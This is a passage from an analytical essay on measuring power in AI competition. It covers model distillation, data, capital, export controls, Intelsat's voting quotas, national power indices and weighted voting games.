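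How much of the teacher's capability the student acquires depends on the student's size and on the skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for students of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 on MATH but only 33.8 on GPQA.

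Distillation also needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* describes a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples. A developer can also reuse each expensive answer from the teacher in many rounds of training.

Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation common practice. AsiaOne's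 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) cites two people familiar with Chinese developers, who told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, offers a technical reason to doubt the American account. Distilled answers mostly give a model a good starting point. The large gains come later from reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts at tasks and strengthens whatever worked. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning without any starting examples, though this was less efficient.

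Epoch AI takes a middle position, which fits the evidence best. It estimates that distillation might let a developer match a broad set of capabilities with several times less compute, but probably does not make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Epoch admits that its evidence is patchy. ByteDance's experience is at least consistent with this estimate. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result.

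Whether a partial copy changes who can win depends on how allies' holdings combine. In the three-actor example, C starts at 15 units and A at 60. If the holdings add up, C only has to reach 35 through distillation, because B and C together would then match A's 60 and A could no longer win alone. If a coalition is only as strong as its best model, A would still beat B and C together even if C reached 59. Anyone who claims that distillation has upset the balance of power is therefore also assuming something about how well the followers can combine.

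### Public scores and unreleased models

Anyone with access to a model can assess its weights by testing it, but the scores depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open models tune harder for them than developers of closed models do.

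SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only five points behind Fable 5. The gap was much wider when British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking skills for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A rival that relied on the general index would have badly misjudged a contest in cyberattack.

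Some open models do better. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, as evidence against the White House's view that distilled models fall short of the originals. Estimates of the typical lag in cybersecurity are also moderate. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, and an October entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months.

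A bigger problem is that outsiders can't test unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. In its data, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score.

A single hidden model can mislead everyone else about who would win. In the earlier example, after C has copied A's weights, A and C have 60 units each and B has 25, so any two of them together can beat the third. But if A has meanwhile trained a model worth 90 and kept it internal, A can beat B and C together, because they have only 85. B and C would still believe they were safe as long as they stood together. Such errors also favour whoever is ahead, since the leader has the most to hide.

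### Public text cancels out

Training data is non-rival too, but allies gain more from pooling some of it than from pooling weights. Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized powers to build frontier models together, point out that most of the data needed is already public on the internet. Two allies that have each downloaded the public web gain nothing by pooling their copies.

Suppose that three companies each have the same 900 units of public text, and that A also has 60 units of private data, B has 25 and C has 15. Simple addition gives B and C 1,840 units against A's 960. But their pooled collection contains the public text only once, so it comes to 900 + 25 + 15 = 940 units, and A has more data than both of them together. More generally, if P is the public stock and dᵢ is the private data of company i, the data of a coalition K is

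P + Σ dᵢ, summed over the members of K.

P appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels out. Public text therefore drops out in the same way as an openly released model, while private data adds up as long as the companies' collections do not overlap. (Whether a lead of 960 to 940 would decide anything is another matter.)

Synthetic data, or data generated by a model, has made public text somewhat less scarce. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on how much distillation contributed, since distillation was only part of the process. OpenAI also used synthetic data for the early training of GPT-5, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*.

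### Records, users and practice tasks

Proprietary records are the data most worth pooling. A hospital's case files and a manufacturer's test results overlap little, so a coalition with both knows more than either owner did. Pooling also helps with answers that experts write for training, which Abecassis and colleagues count among the most expensive data to get. Allies could split the cost instead of each paying for the same work.

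Synthetic data has made expert answers much less scarce, at least for followers. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for these answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* suggests that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models instead because this is far cheaper and gives much of the same quality, and that they could hire experts at home if they lost access. A model probably could not replace the hospital's case files in the same way. It can generate plausible files, but they would not show what happened to patients whose records it has never had.

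Companies collect user interactions by running a service, so this data is closer to a flow than to a stock. Allies that pool it can gain something new if they serve different customers, but they gain less if both mainly help programmers fix the same sorts of bugs. A company that loses its users stops receiving new data, even if it keeps its old records.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack data of their own, while those inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business, as Google uses YouTube for its Gemini models. On this view, synthetic data is a substitute for having users. The argument is plausible for small companies, but Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba counts against it, since Alibaba has plenty of customers. A company with its own data may still want a rival's answers,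 because records of users' requests do not show the best way to fulfil them.

Training environments are the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, each with an automatic check of the result. For example, a model might have to repair a program, which is then tested automatically. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, progress in reinforcement learning usually depends on having reliable checks and varied environments that a model can't cheat. Two developers with different environments would gain from pooling them, because a model that practises on both sets learns a wider range of tasks.

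AI has also begun to make environments cheaper. Anthropic found that distillers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. Generating a task is easier than making sure its check rewards only real solutions, so good environments are probably scarcer than the total number suggests. Using environments also takes compute, because the model has to attempt each task many times. An ally that contributes environments but no chips therefore gives the coalition more tasks without the compute to train on them.

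## Capital

Money avoids the problem that copying causes for weights and data. A company that pays a rival $1 billion has $1 billion less afterwards, and two allies with $10 billion each can spend $20 billion together. Money is also finely divisible, so a threatened actor could pay an attacker exactly enough to bring the attacker to half of the total. No other candidate is as easy to divide, transfer and add. But money helps in a contest over AI only after its owner has turned it into chips, electricity and staff, so decisiveness is the hard test for it.

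### Which quantity to count

A company's "capital" can mean its revenue, its cash and ability to borrow, its market value or its planned spending. How companies rank depends on which measure an analyst picks.

| Quantity | Figures, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Market value, November 2026 | Apple $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion, Nvidia $3.6 trillion, SpaceX $1.95 trillion, Anthropic $1.75 trillion |
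| Money raised by going public in 2026 | Anthropic $81 billion, SpaceX $75 billion |
| Revenue, as a yearly rate | Anthropic $68 billion, OpenAI $50 billion |
| Commitments to buy compute | Anthropic $895 billion, OpenAI $600 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI $13.5 billion, Anthropic $0.6 billion |

Market value is the easiest of these to look up and probably the worst guide to what a company can spend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on its first day as a public company, raising $81 billion from only about one in eighteen of its shares. Its value started the day at $1.5 trillion, passed $2 trillion before noon and closed at $1.75 trillion, while its chips, models and staff stayed the same. Apple tops the list, but according to the consulting firm BCG, Apple works with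 OpenAI, and in China with Alibaba, to provide its AI features.

Adding up companies' market values also double-counts any stakes they hold in one another. BCG counts more than $1.5 trillion of deals since 2024 among American AI developers, chip designers, cloud companies and investors, including some purchases of one another's shares. If a company worth 100 units owns a stake of 10 in a developer worth 40, their values sum to 140, but only to 130 if the stake is counted once.

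Revenue is money a company actually receives, though outsiders can still get it wrong. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI is still private, and its figure of $50 billion is partly a forecast. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that the company adds projected customer usage to its subscription income.

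Earlier reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, about $20 billion more than the newer figure. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the earlier figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. That figure would have put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic, so which company has more revenue may depend on how partner sales are counted.

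What a company can raise limits its cash, and investors lend or buy shares according to how well they expect the company to do. Landymore reports that OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. Borrowing capacity is an awkward power resource because holdings determine who wins in the basic model, but here they also depend on who investors expect to win. A developer that seems to be losing can raise less, which weakens it further.

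Commitments to buy compute are hard to classify because they secure compute that rivals then can't have, but also commit the company to payments that could ruin it if sales stall. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* put OpenAI's commitments at $600 billion in the spring of 2026, or twelve years of revenue at the rate it reached in November.

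### Capital by country

The United States leads China by a wide margin in corporate spending. BCG puts the capital spending of the largest American technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025, against $63 billion in China, and expects the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026. American startups have also raised around $380 billion in AI-related venture capital since 2023.

The gap between the two countries looks smaller when measured by data-centre capacity. At the end of 2025, the United States had more than 50 gigawatts, China had 31 and the European Union had 12. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, and BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much computing power suited to AI as China. The American lead is about 1.6 to 1, 6 to 1 or 8 to 1, depending on what is measured.

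State funding and pledges are harder to compare. China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). France has announced investment commitments of €109 billion, or $112 billion. These pledges exceed China's capital spending for 2025, but they do not put France ahead, because a pledge can take years to spend and the whole EU has much less data-centre capacity than China.

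BCG's own score for capital also includes sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, on the grounds that a government could use them for a large national bet on AI. Including these funds measures what a state could spend, which presumably favours the oil-rich Gulf states regardless of how much they spend on AI now.

### Whether the richer side wins

Despite a sixfold advantage in capital spending, American companies do not have a secure lead in models. BCG finds that the best Chinese models have stayed close to the American ones since January 2025 and are far cheaper to use. In May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens, while GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. Two months later, Moonshot had to turn subscribers away for lack of compute, which suggests that capital matters more for serving large numbers of customers.

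The two leading American developers don't fit a simple rule either. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to Landymore, yet Anthropic overtook it in sales. OpenAI may have spent its money badly, but that is the kind of excuse Baldwin complained about.

Money still matters, since a developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's budget could not train a comparable model from scratch. But it works more like an entry requirement than a way to rank the actors who meet it, and a balance-of-power model has to rank them.

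### Delay

An actor that decides to spend more on compute has to wait for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia GB200 chips and applied it to ten countries. They assume that a chip initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. They then subtract costs and taxes and discount future income at about 6 percent a year. In their model, a data centre in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and opening it a year late reduces that value by about $550 million.

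The delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million) and about three times as much as a 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan ($172 million). The paper concludes that governments should speed up permits and grid connections before offering subsidies.

The $550 million is close to what discounting alone would produce. At a discount rate of 6 percent a year, $10 billion received a year late is worth $566 million less today. The figure therefore seems to include almost nothing for what rivals do during the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this separately, noting that a developer with earlier access to compute can train better models, win more customers and use its models to build the next ones. A year's delay that loses an investor 5.5 percent could drop a developer out of the leading group, since open models trail closed ones by about four months.

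Construction times also differ between countries. The paper estimates 22 months from the start of a project to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is the average of 18 months for sites that generate their own power and 30 months for sites that wait for a grid connection. All of these estimates are rough, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate to low confidence in those for countries outside the United States.

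If two actors pay for identical data centres on the same day, one in Texas and one in Germany, then on these estimates the Texas data centre will have working chips a year and a half before the German one. If the contest is over within three years, the money spent in Germany contributes nothing. A count of capital would still rate the two actors as equal throughout.

The amount of compute a given sum buys also changes over time. The United States is the second-best location in the model, after the Emirates. A one-year delay would put it behind Finland, Canada and India too, and a long war in the Gulf could drop the Emirates to sixth place.

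Shortages prevent the compute that allies buy in the next year or two from adding up the way their money does. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold its whole output through 2028, and large transformers can take up to five years to arrive. Two allies that pool their budgets can outbid others for the same turbines, but they can't make the factories produce twice as many.

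A company that needs compute quickly can rent chips that are already running. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and Rijo links this spending to its swing from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Each rented chip is one that another customer cannot use, so renting is much closer than building to the constant total in the basic model.

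Delay also undermines the rescue by gift. In the example with four companies, D can pay A in dollars within seconds, but A gets no stronger until it has turned the money into compute. If that requires building a new data centre, B has about two years to make a counter-offer.

### Prohibition

A rich buyer can pay the higher chip prices that a tariff causes, but an export control can make chips unavailable at any price. American rules restrict which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and BCG's index of compute lowers a country's score for chip access to 0.75 or 0.5 depending on how tight the restrictions are.

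China has added its own restrictions. BCG reports that the government has barred ByteDance and other large Chinese companies from using some high-end American chips even when Washington permitted the sale, and that it requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips to replace the American ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. They also think it has more than enough land and electricity for every chip it can produce. More money might therefore help China build chip factories for the next decade, but it would add little compute this year.

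Money is generally fungible, but a dollar in Beijing and a dollar in California are not interchangeable in a contest over compute. This difference can change which actors are essential. Suppose the four companies' holdings of 40, 24, 18 and 18 are money, and nobody will sell chips to D. If D's partners can't buy chips with its money either, only the other 82 units count. Any two of A, B and C can then win without D, so D is inessential even though it has as much money as C.

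If partners can spend D's money, that money counts in full in any coalition with A, B or C, and all four companies are essential again. D would still have to trust whichever partner owned the chips. A modeller who uses capital therefore has to know what the rules forbid an actor to buy and whether its partners can buy it on the actor's behalf.

### Votes for money at Intelsat

Governments can also agree to make money a measure of power. In 1964, the United States and eighteen other countries planned a joint organisation, later known as Intelsat, to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, published by the UK Foreign Office in 1966, gave each member a quota, which was its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The planned cost was $200 million, so the American quota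 of 61.0 percent meant a contribution of $122 million.

Quotas depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This measure favoured the United States, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex and *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a law journal note, both give 61.0. The United Kingdom had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and Canada had 3.75.

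Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. Fourteen kinds of major decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which was 73.5 votes when all nineteen countries took part. The other eighteen had 39 votes between them, so the United States could block any major decision but could not pass one without help. On some matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 votes if the members had not agreed within sixty days.

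| Decision | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of those cast | Impossible |
| Major | 73.5 | More than 26.5 |
| Certain major decisions after sixty days | 69.5 | More than 30.5 |

Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6 votes, too few to block a major decision. With Canada and Australia they had 27.1, which was enough. The European members, including the Vatican, had 30.5, enough to block a decision at first but just too few after sixty days. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan then had exactly the 69.5 votes they needed, while the United States and Britain were 0.1 short.

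The Europeans could therefore only delay a launch contract, but they could permanently block a change in the price of using the satellites. The power to block a decision and the power to win one differed much more here than under the majority rule. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so the rules mattered more as a threat than in actual votes.

New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion. The American share could fall to about 50.6 percent (83 percent of 61.0), still enough for a veto. But the required margin stayed at 12.5 votes, so each new member gave the United States another possible partner. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent regardless of use, which broke the link between money and votes for the largest member.

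Intelsat's quotas measured influence inside the organisation, so a country that had paid for 8 percent of the satellites had 8 percent of the votes. But the quotas were a poor guide to which countries could manage without Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology. The American government controlled the rockets, so a country with 8 percent of the votes could not have launched any of the satellites it had helped pay for.

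Forethought, a research organisation, suggests early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. Intelsat's voting rules gave the United States primary control and its allies real influence, and the founders negotiated the interim agreement in only two years. Forethought considers Intelsat a promising design if governments want such a project, but doesn't argue that the project would be desirable. Its later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and would give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice.

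Forethought points out that the United States hardly needed its allies' technology to build satellites, but depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for AI chips. If an AI project set voting quotas by investment, the Netherlands would get the share of a small economy. Its government would have good reason to reject that formula, because the country could cause more trouble by leaving than many larger contributors could.

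Investors could also get a say in AGI development without a treaty. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules, with shareholders from many countries. The proposal requires, among other things, a lower risk of expropriation, because foreign shareholders have a claim on the company only as long as its home government respects their property.

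## Combining several resources into one number

A modeller who thinks no single resource measures power well can try to combine several into one number. Political scientists have long done this for states, and several organisations now publish similar rankings for AI. But a formula gives each actor a number even when no set of such numbers could show which coalitions win.

### Indices of national power

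The standard combination is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, the index of the Correlates of War Project that Baldwin thought more useful than most. It has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state's score is the average of its six shares of the world total. If xᵢₖ is the amount of component k that state i has, and Xₖ is the world total, then

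CINCᵢ = (1/6) Σₖ xᵢₖ / Xₖ.

The index is additive. If two states merged, their score would be the sum of their old scores, because their steel and soldiers would be counted together. Since all scores also sum to 1, a modeller could use CINC unchanged in the majority rule, with 0.5 as the threshold.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) averages a state's shares of six world totals, but power isn't necessarily additive. An average treats the components as perfect substitutes, so a state can make up for losing 3 percent of the world's soldiers by gaining 3 percent of the world's steel production. A state that made all the world's steel and had nothing else would score only a sixth of the maximum. CINC also favours populous countries with heavy industry, and it has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, when hardly anyone thought China was stronger.

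In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley proposed a different measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. A poor country with a huge population may have a large economy but uses most of it to feed, house and police its own people. GDP per head is a rough guide to how much is left over. China had a larger economy than Britain during the Opium Wars and lost both wars. Beckley found that his measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than either GDP or CINC.

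With Y for GDP and N for population, Beckley's measure is Y²/N, and it is not additive. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any numbers a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂:

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² ≤ (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²).

Take two states, and let a be each state's Y/√N and b its √N. Each product ab is then just Y. Dividing both sides by N₁ + N₂ gives

(Y₁ + Y₂)² / (N₁ + N₂) ≤ Y₁²/N₁ + Y₂²/N₂.

The left side is the merged state's score, so a merged state never scores higher than the sum of the two original states' scores. The two sides are equal only if both states have the same GDP per head.

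When power is measured as GDP squared divided by population, merging two states can greatly reduce their score. Suppose state A has a GDP of 100 and a population of 10, and state B has the same GDP and a population of 100. A scores 1,000 and B scores 100, but together they score 200²/110, or about 364. State C, with a GDP of 100 and a population of 20, scores 500, which is less than A's score alone but more than the combined score of A and B.

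Beckley's measure is for comparing individual states. Adding up allies' separate scores is probably more sensible than scoring them as one state, because an alliance doesn't require A to feed B's people. But the formula doesn't specify how to combine allies, so the modeller has to decide, and the choice determines whether A and B beat C.

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel tested how well CINC predicts the results of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers usually compare the two sides by dividing one state's CINC score by the sum of both. Carroll and Kenkel found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting whether either side would win or the dispute would end in stalemate. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data, and the resulting score was about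 ten times better.

Some of CINC's poor record may come from the disputes themselves. States that expect to lose badly tend to avoid disputes, and the outcomes of those that occur often depend on how much each side cares. But Carroll and Kenkel's score faced the same difficulties and did much better, so CINC's averaging must lose a good deal of useful information. For coalition theory, the drawback of their score is that it can't be added up across a coalition, because it gives a set of probabilities for each pair of states rather than a number for each state.

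Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that such indices, and much of the debate about technology, focus on the wrong things. According to Ding, countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity through their whole economy than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. Germany led in chemicals before 1914, but the United States spread machine-making skills more widely and became the leading economy. Ding has also argued that China does much better on measures of innovation than on measures of adoption.

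Adoption is awkward to add to an index because it works more like a multiplier. Suppose a state's power is its stock of chips times the share its economy can use well. One state has 100 chips and uses half of them well, and another has 50 and uses all of them well, so both have a power of 50. If the first state gives the second ten chips, it loses 5 units of power and the second gains 10, so the total is no longer constant. How much adoption matters depends on how long the contest lasts. Ding's cases took decades, while a race to train a better model may take months.

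### The weights in AI indices

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes three large indices that compare countries on AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and jurisdictions with 38 indicators, the AGILE Index covers 40 countries with 43 indicators, and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments. All three give at least some credit for good government, but a country can protect its citizens from badly designed algorithms and still lack the power to overcome any other actor.

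The indices also differ in who chooses the weights. The 2024 edition of the readiness index took an equally weighted average of its scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool has eight groups of indicators and lets users change the weights. Stanford's approach makes it clearer that the weights are a matter of judgement, since there is no neutral way to decide how many research papers should count as much as a data centre.

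The choice of weights can determine who wins. Suppose states A, B and C have 60, 25 and 15 percent of the compute, and 20, 45 and 35 percent of the research papers. If compute and papers count equally, the states score 40, 35 and 25, and any two of them can beat the third. If compute counts for four-fifths, they score 52, 29 and 19, and A can beat the other two together. A gains this advantage once the weight on compute passes three-quarters, and a modeller could defend a weight above or below that.

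Most AI indices are not additive either. They typically score each country from 0 to 100, and Singapore comes out close to the United States on the readiness index. But nobody would conclude from adding their scores that Singapore and South Korea together could overcome the United States. Prabhakar and colleagues avoid the problem by listing countries' compute, economies and talent separately. They note, for example, that sources define AI jobs too differently for their estimates to go into one ranking.

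### When one number per actor can exist

A modeller can also start with a list of the coalitions that can win and ask whether any set of numbers would produce it. Game theorists call such a list a simple game if the coalition of all actors wins, the empty coalition loses, and adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. (Beckley's formula broke the last condition when A merged with B.) A simple game is weighted if there is a quota and a number for each actor, called its voting weight, such that a coalition wins exactly when its members' voting weights add up to at least the quota. (Voting weights are unrelated to the weights of a trained model.)

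*Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) sets out Alan Taylor and William Zwicker's theorem that a simple game is weighted if and only if it is trade robust. In a trade, any number of winning coalitions, with repeats allowed, exchange members so that each actor belongs to as many coalitions after the trade as before. A game is trade robust if no trade turns all the winning coalitions involved into losing ones.

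Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Each winning coalition reaches the quota q, so the voting weights of k winning coalitions add up to at least kq. A trade moves actors between the coalitions but leaves this total unchanged. If all k coalitions lost after the trade, each would have less than q, so the total would be less than kq, which is impossible.

The other half is that a trade of this kind exists whenever there are no voting weights. Kawana and Matsui (2021), in *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games*, prove this using Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Each winning or losing coalition gives one inequality that the voting weights have to satisfy. If no voting weights satisfy all of them, some combination of the inequalities is contradictory and can be written out as a trade. Kawana and Matsui also reduce the number of trades anyone has to check.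 For five actors, Taylor and Zwicker's original bound allowed for trades among about 4.3 billion coalitions, while the new bound is nine.

Voting weights can sometimes represent a veto. A resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. Freixas and colleagues give each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the other ten members a weight of 1, and set the quota at 39. The five permanent members and any four others total exactly 39, but without one permanent member, the other fourteen members total only 38. So a model with one number per actor can still include a company that controls a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with no quick substitute.

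A single number per member may not work when a coalition needs two things that different members supply. An amendment to Canada's constitution requires seven of the ten provinces, with at least half of the population among them. On an old census, Quebec and six smaller provinces could pass an amendment, and so could Ontario and six smaller provinces. If the first coalition trades British Columbia and Alberta for Ontario, it has only six provinces, and the second has eight provinces but just 37 percent of the population. Both coalitions now lose. Although the number of provinces and the number of people are each additive, no set of voting weights can reproduce this rule, because the trade would leave the coalitions' combined weight unchanged and so could not make both lose.

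### A chipmaker, two funders and two research groups

An AI race could easily have the same structure. Suppose only actor 5 makes chips, only actors 1 and 2 have energy and money, and only actors 3 and 4 have researchers. A coalition needs all of these resources to win, so it must include actor 5, at least one of actors 1 and 2, and at least one of actors 3 and 4. There are four minimal winning coalitions, each with actor 5 and one actor from each pair.

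The coalitions {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5} both win. If they swap actor 3 for actor 2, they become {1, 2, 5}, which has no researchers, and {3, 4, 5}, which has neither energy nor money, so both lose. By Taylor and Zwicker's theorem, this game has no voting weights, so no index of any kind can identify its winning coalitions.

Actors 1 and 3 can't even be ranked, because actors 4 and 5 win with actor 1 but not with actor 3, while actors 2 and 5 win with actor 3 but not with actor 1. Freixas and colleagues call a game complete if every pair of actors can be ranked. A game is complete exactly when no one-for-one swap between two winning coalitions makes both of them lose, so the swap above shows that this game is not complete. In the Canadian example, by contrast, Ontario ranks above Alberta in every situation, but there are still no voting weights.

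An index would give a misleading picture of the contest. Suppose a modeller copies CINC and averages each actor's share of the chips, its share of the energy and money, and its share of the researchers. Actor 5 then scores a third, and each of the others scores a sixth if the members of each pair have equal shares. Actors 1 to 4 together have two-thirds and seem to win easily, although they cannot make any chips.

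The minimal blocking coalitions are {5}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and none of them can win. Coalitions that can block but not win are common here, though rare under the majority rule. Five actors can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. In the earlier example, with holdings of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, sixteen coalitions win and the other sixteen lose to them. Here, nine win, nine lose to them, and the remaining fourteen can neither win nor be beaten by the actors outside them.

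All five actors are essential, but this no longer shows that they will survive, because a threatened actor has no halfway point to which it could bring an attacker. If actor 1 gives its money to actor 5, for example, actor 5 still needs researchers. The definitions of winning, blocking and essential coalitions still work without a single number, because they depend only on which coalitions win.

### How many numbers are enough

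Two numbers per actor are enough for this example, if a coalition has to reach a quota for each of them.

| | Chips, energy and money | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actor 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Actor 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Actor 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Actor 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Quota | 3 | 1 |

A coalition needs actor 5 and at least one of actors 1 and 2 to reach 3 in the middle column, and it needs actor 3 or actor 4 to reach 1 in the last column. Coalition {1, 2, 5} has 4 in the middle column but 0 in the last, and {3, 4, 5} has 2 in both, so each misses one of the two thresholds.

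A game's dimension is the smallest number of columns it needs. A weighted game has dimension 1, while the five-actor game and the Canadian rule have dimension 2. The Council of the European Union has the highest known dimension of any real institution. Under its current rule, a proposal passes if at least 55 percent of the member states support it and those states have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It also passes if all but three states support it, whatever their population.

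Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon Voting Rules in the EU Council*, proved that the Council's voting rule had a dimension of at least 7 when the EU had 28 members. Kober and Weltge raised the minimum to 8 in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* (2020). Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, showed that the dimension is at most 24 for the 2014 populations. Without the United Kingdom, they could only show that it is between 8 and 1,362.

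The rule is simpler than these figures suggest, since it fits into one sentence with three conditions. It is awkward to express as a list of quotas that must all be met because it contains an "or", which lets the 25 smallest states win without having 65 percent of the population. Kurz and Napel show that three weighted games are enough if a formula may use both "and" and "or". The same would apply in AI if a coalition could win either with the best chips or with a great many older ones and cheap electricity. A modeller would then do better to write down the two routes than to look for a better index.

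There is also a case for accepting a single number. Kurz, in *Are Weighted Games Sufficiently Good for Binary Voting?*, looks at each member's influence rather than the exact list of winning coalitions. One common measure of influence, the Penrose–Banzhaf index, counts the coalitions in which an actor makes the difference between losing and winning, then divides that count by the sum of all actors' counts. Kurz found a weighted game that matches the distribution of influence in the EU Council to within 0.00001.

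Kurz tested complete games. The five-actor game is not complete, but one number per actor still approximates each actor's influence fairly well. Actor 5 makes the difference in nine coalitions and each of the others in three, so actor 5 has 43 percent of the influence and the others have 14 percent each. If actor 5 has a voting weight of 3, the others have 1 each, and the quota is 5, the shares are 48 and 13 percent, which is close enough for many purposes.

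However, these voting weights give the wrong blocking coalitions. Actor 5 can win with any two partners, including actors 1 and 2, who have no researchers, so neither {3, 4} nor {1, 2} can block any more. Weights of 7 for actor 5, 2 each for actors 1 and 2, and 1 each for actors 3 and 4, with a quota of 10, misclassify only one of the 32 groups, {1, 2, 5}. But counting that group as a winner means that actors 3 and 4, the two research groups, lose their joint veto. A single number per actor can therefore approximate average influence reasonably well and still be wrong about which groups can win or block, which is what a balance-of-power model is supposed to show.

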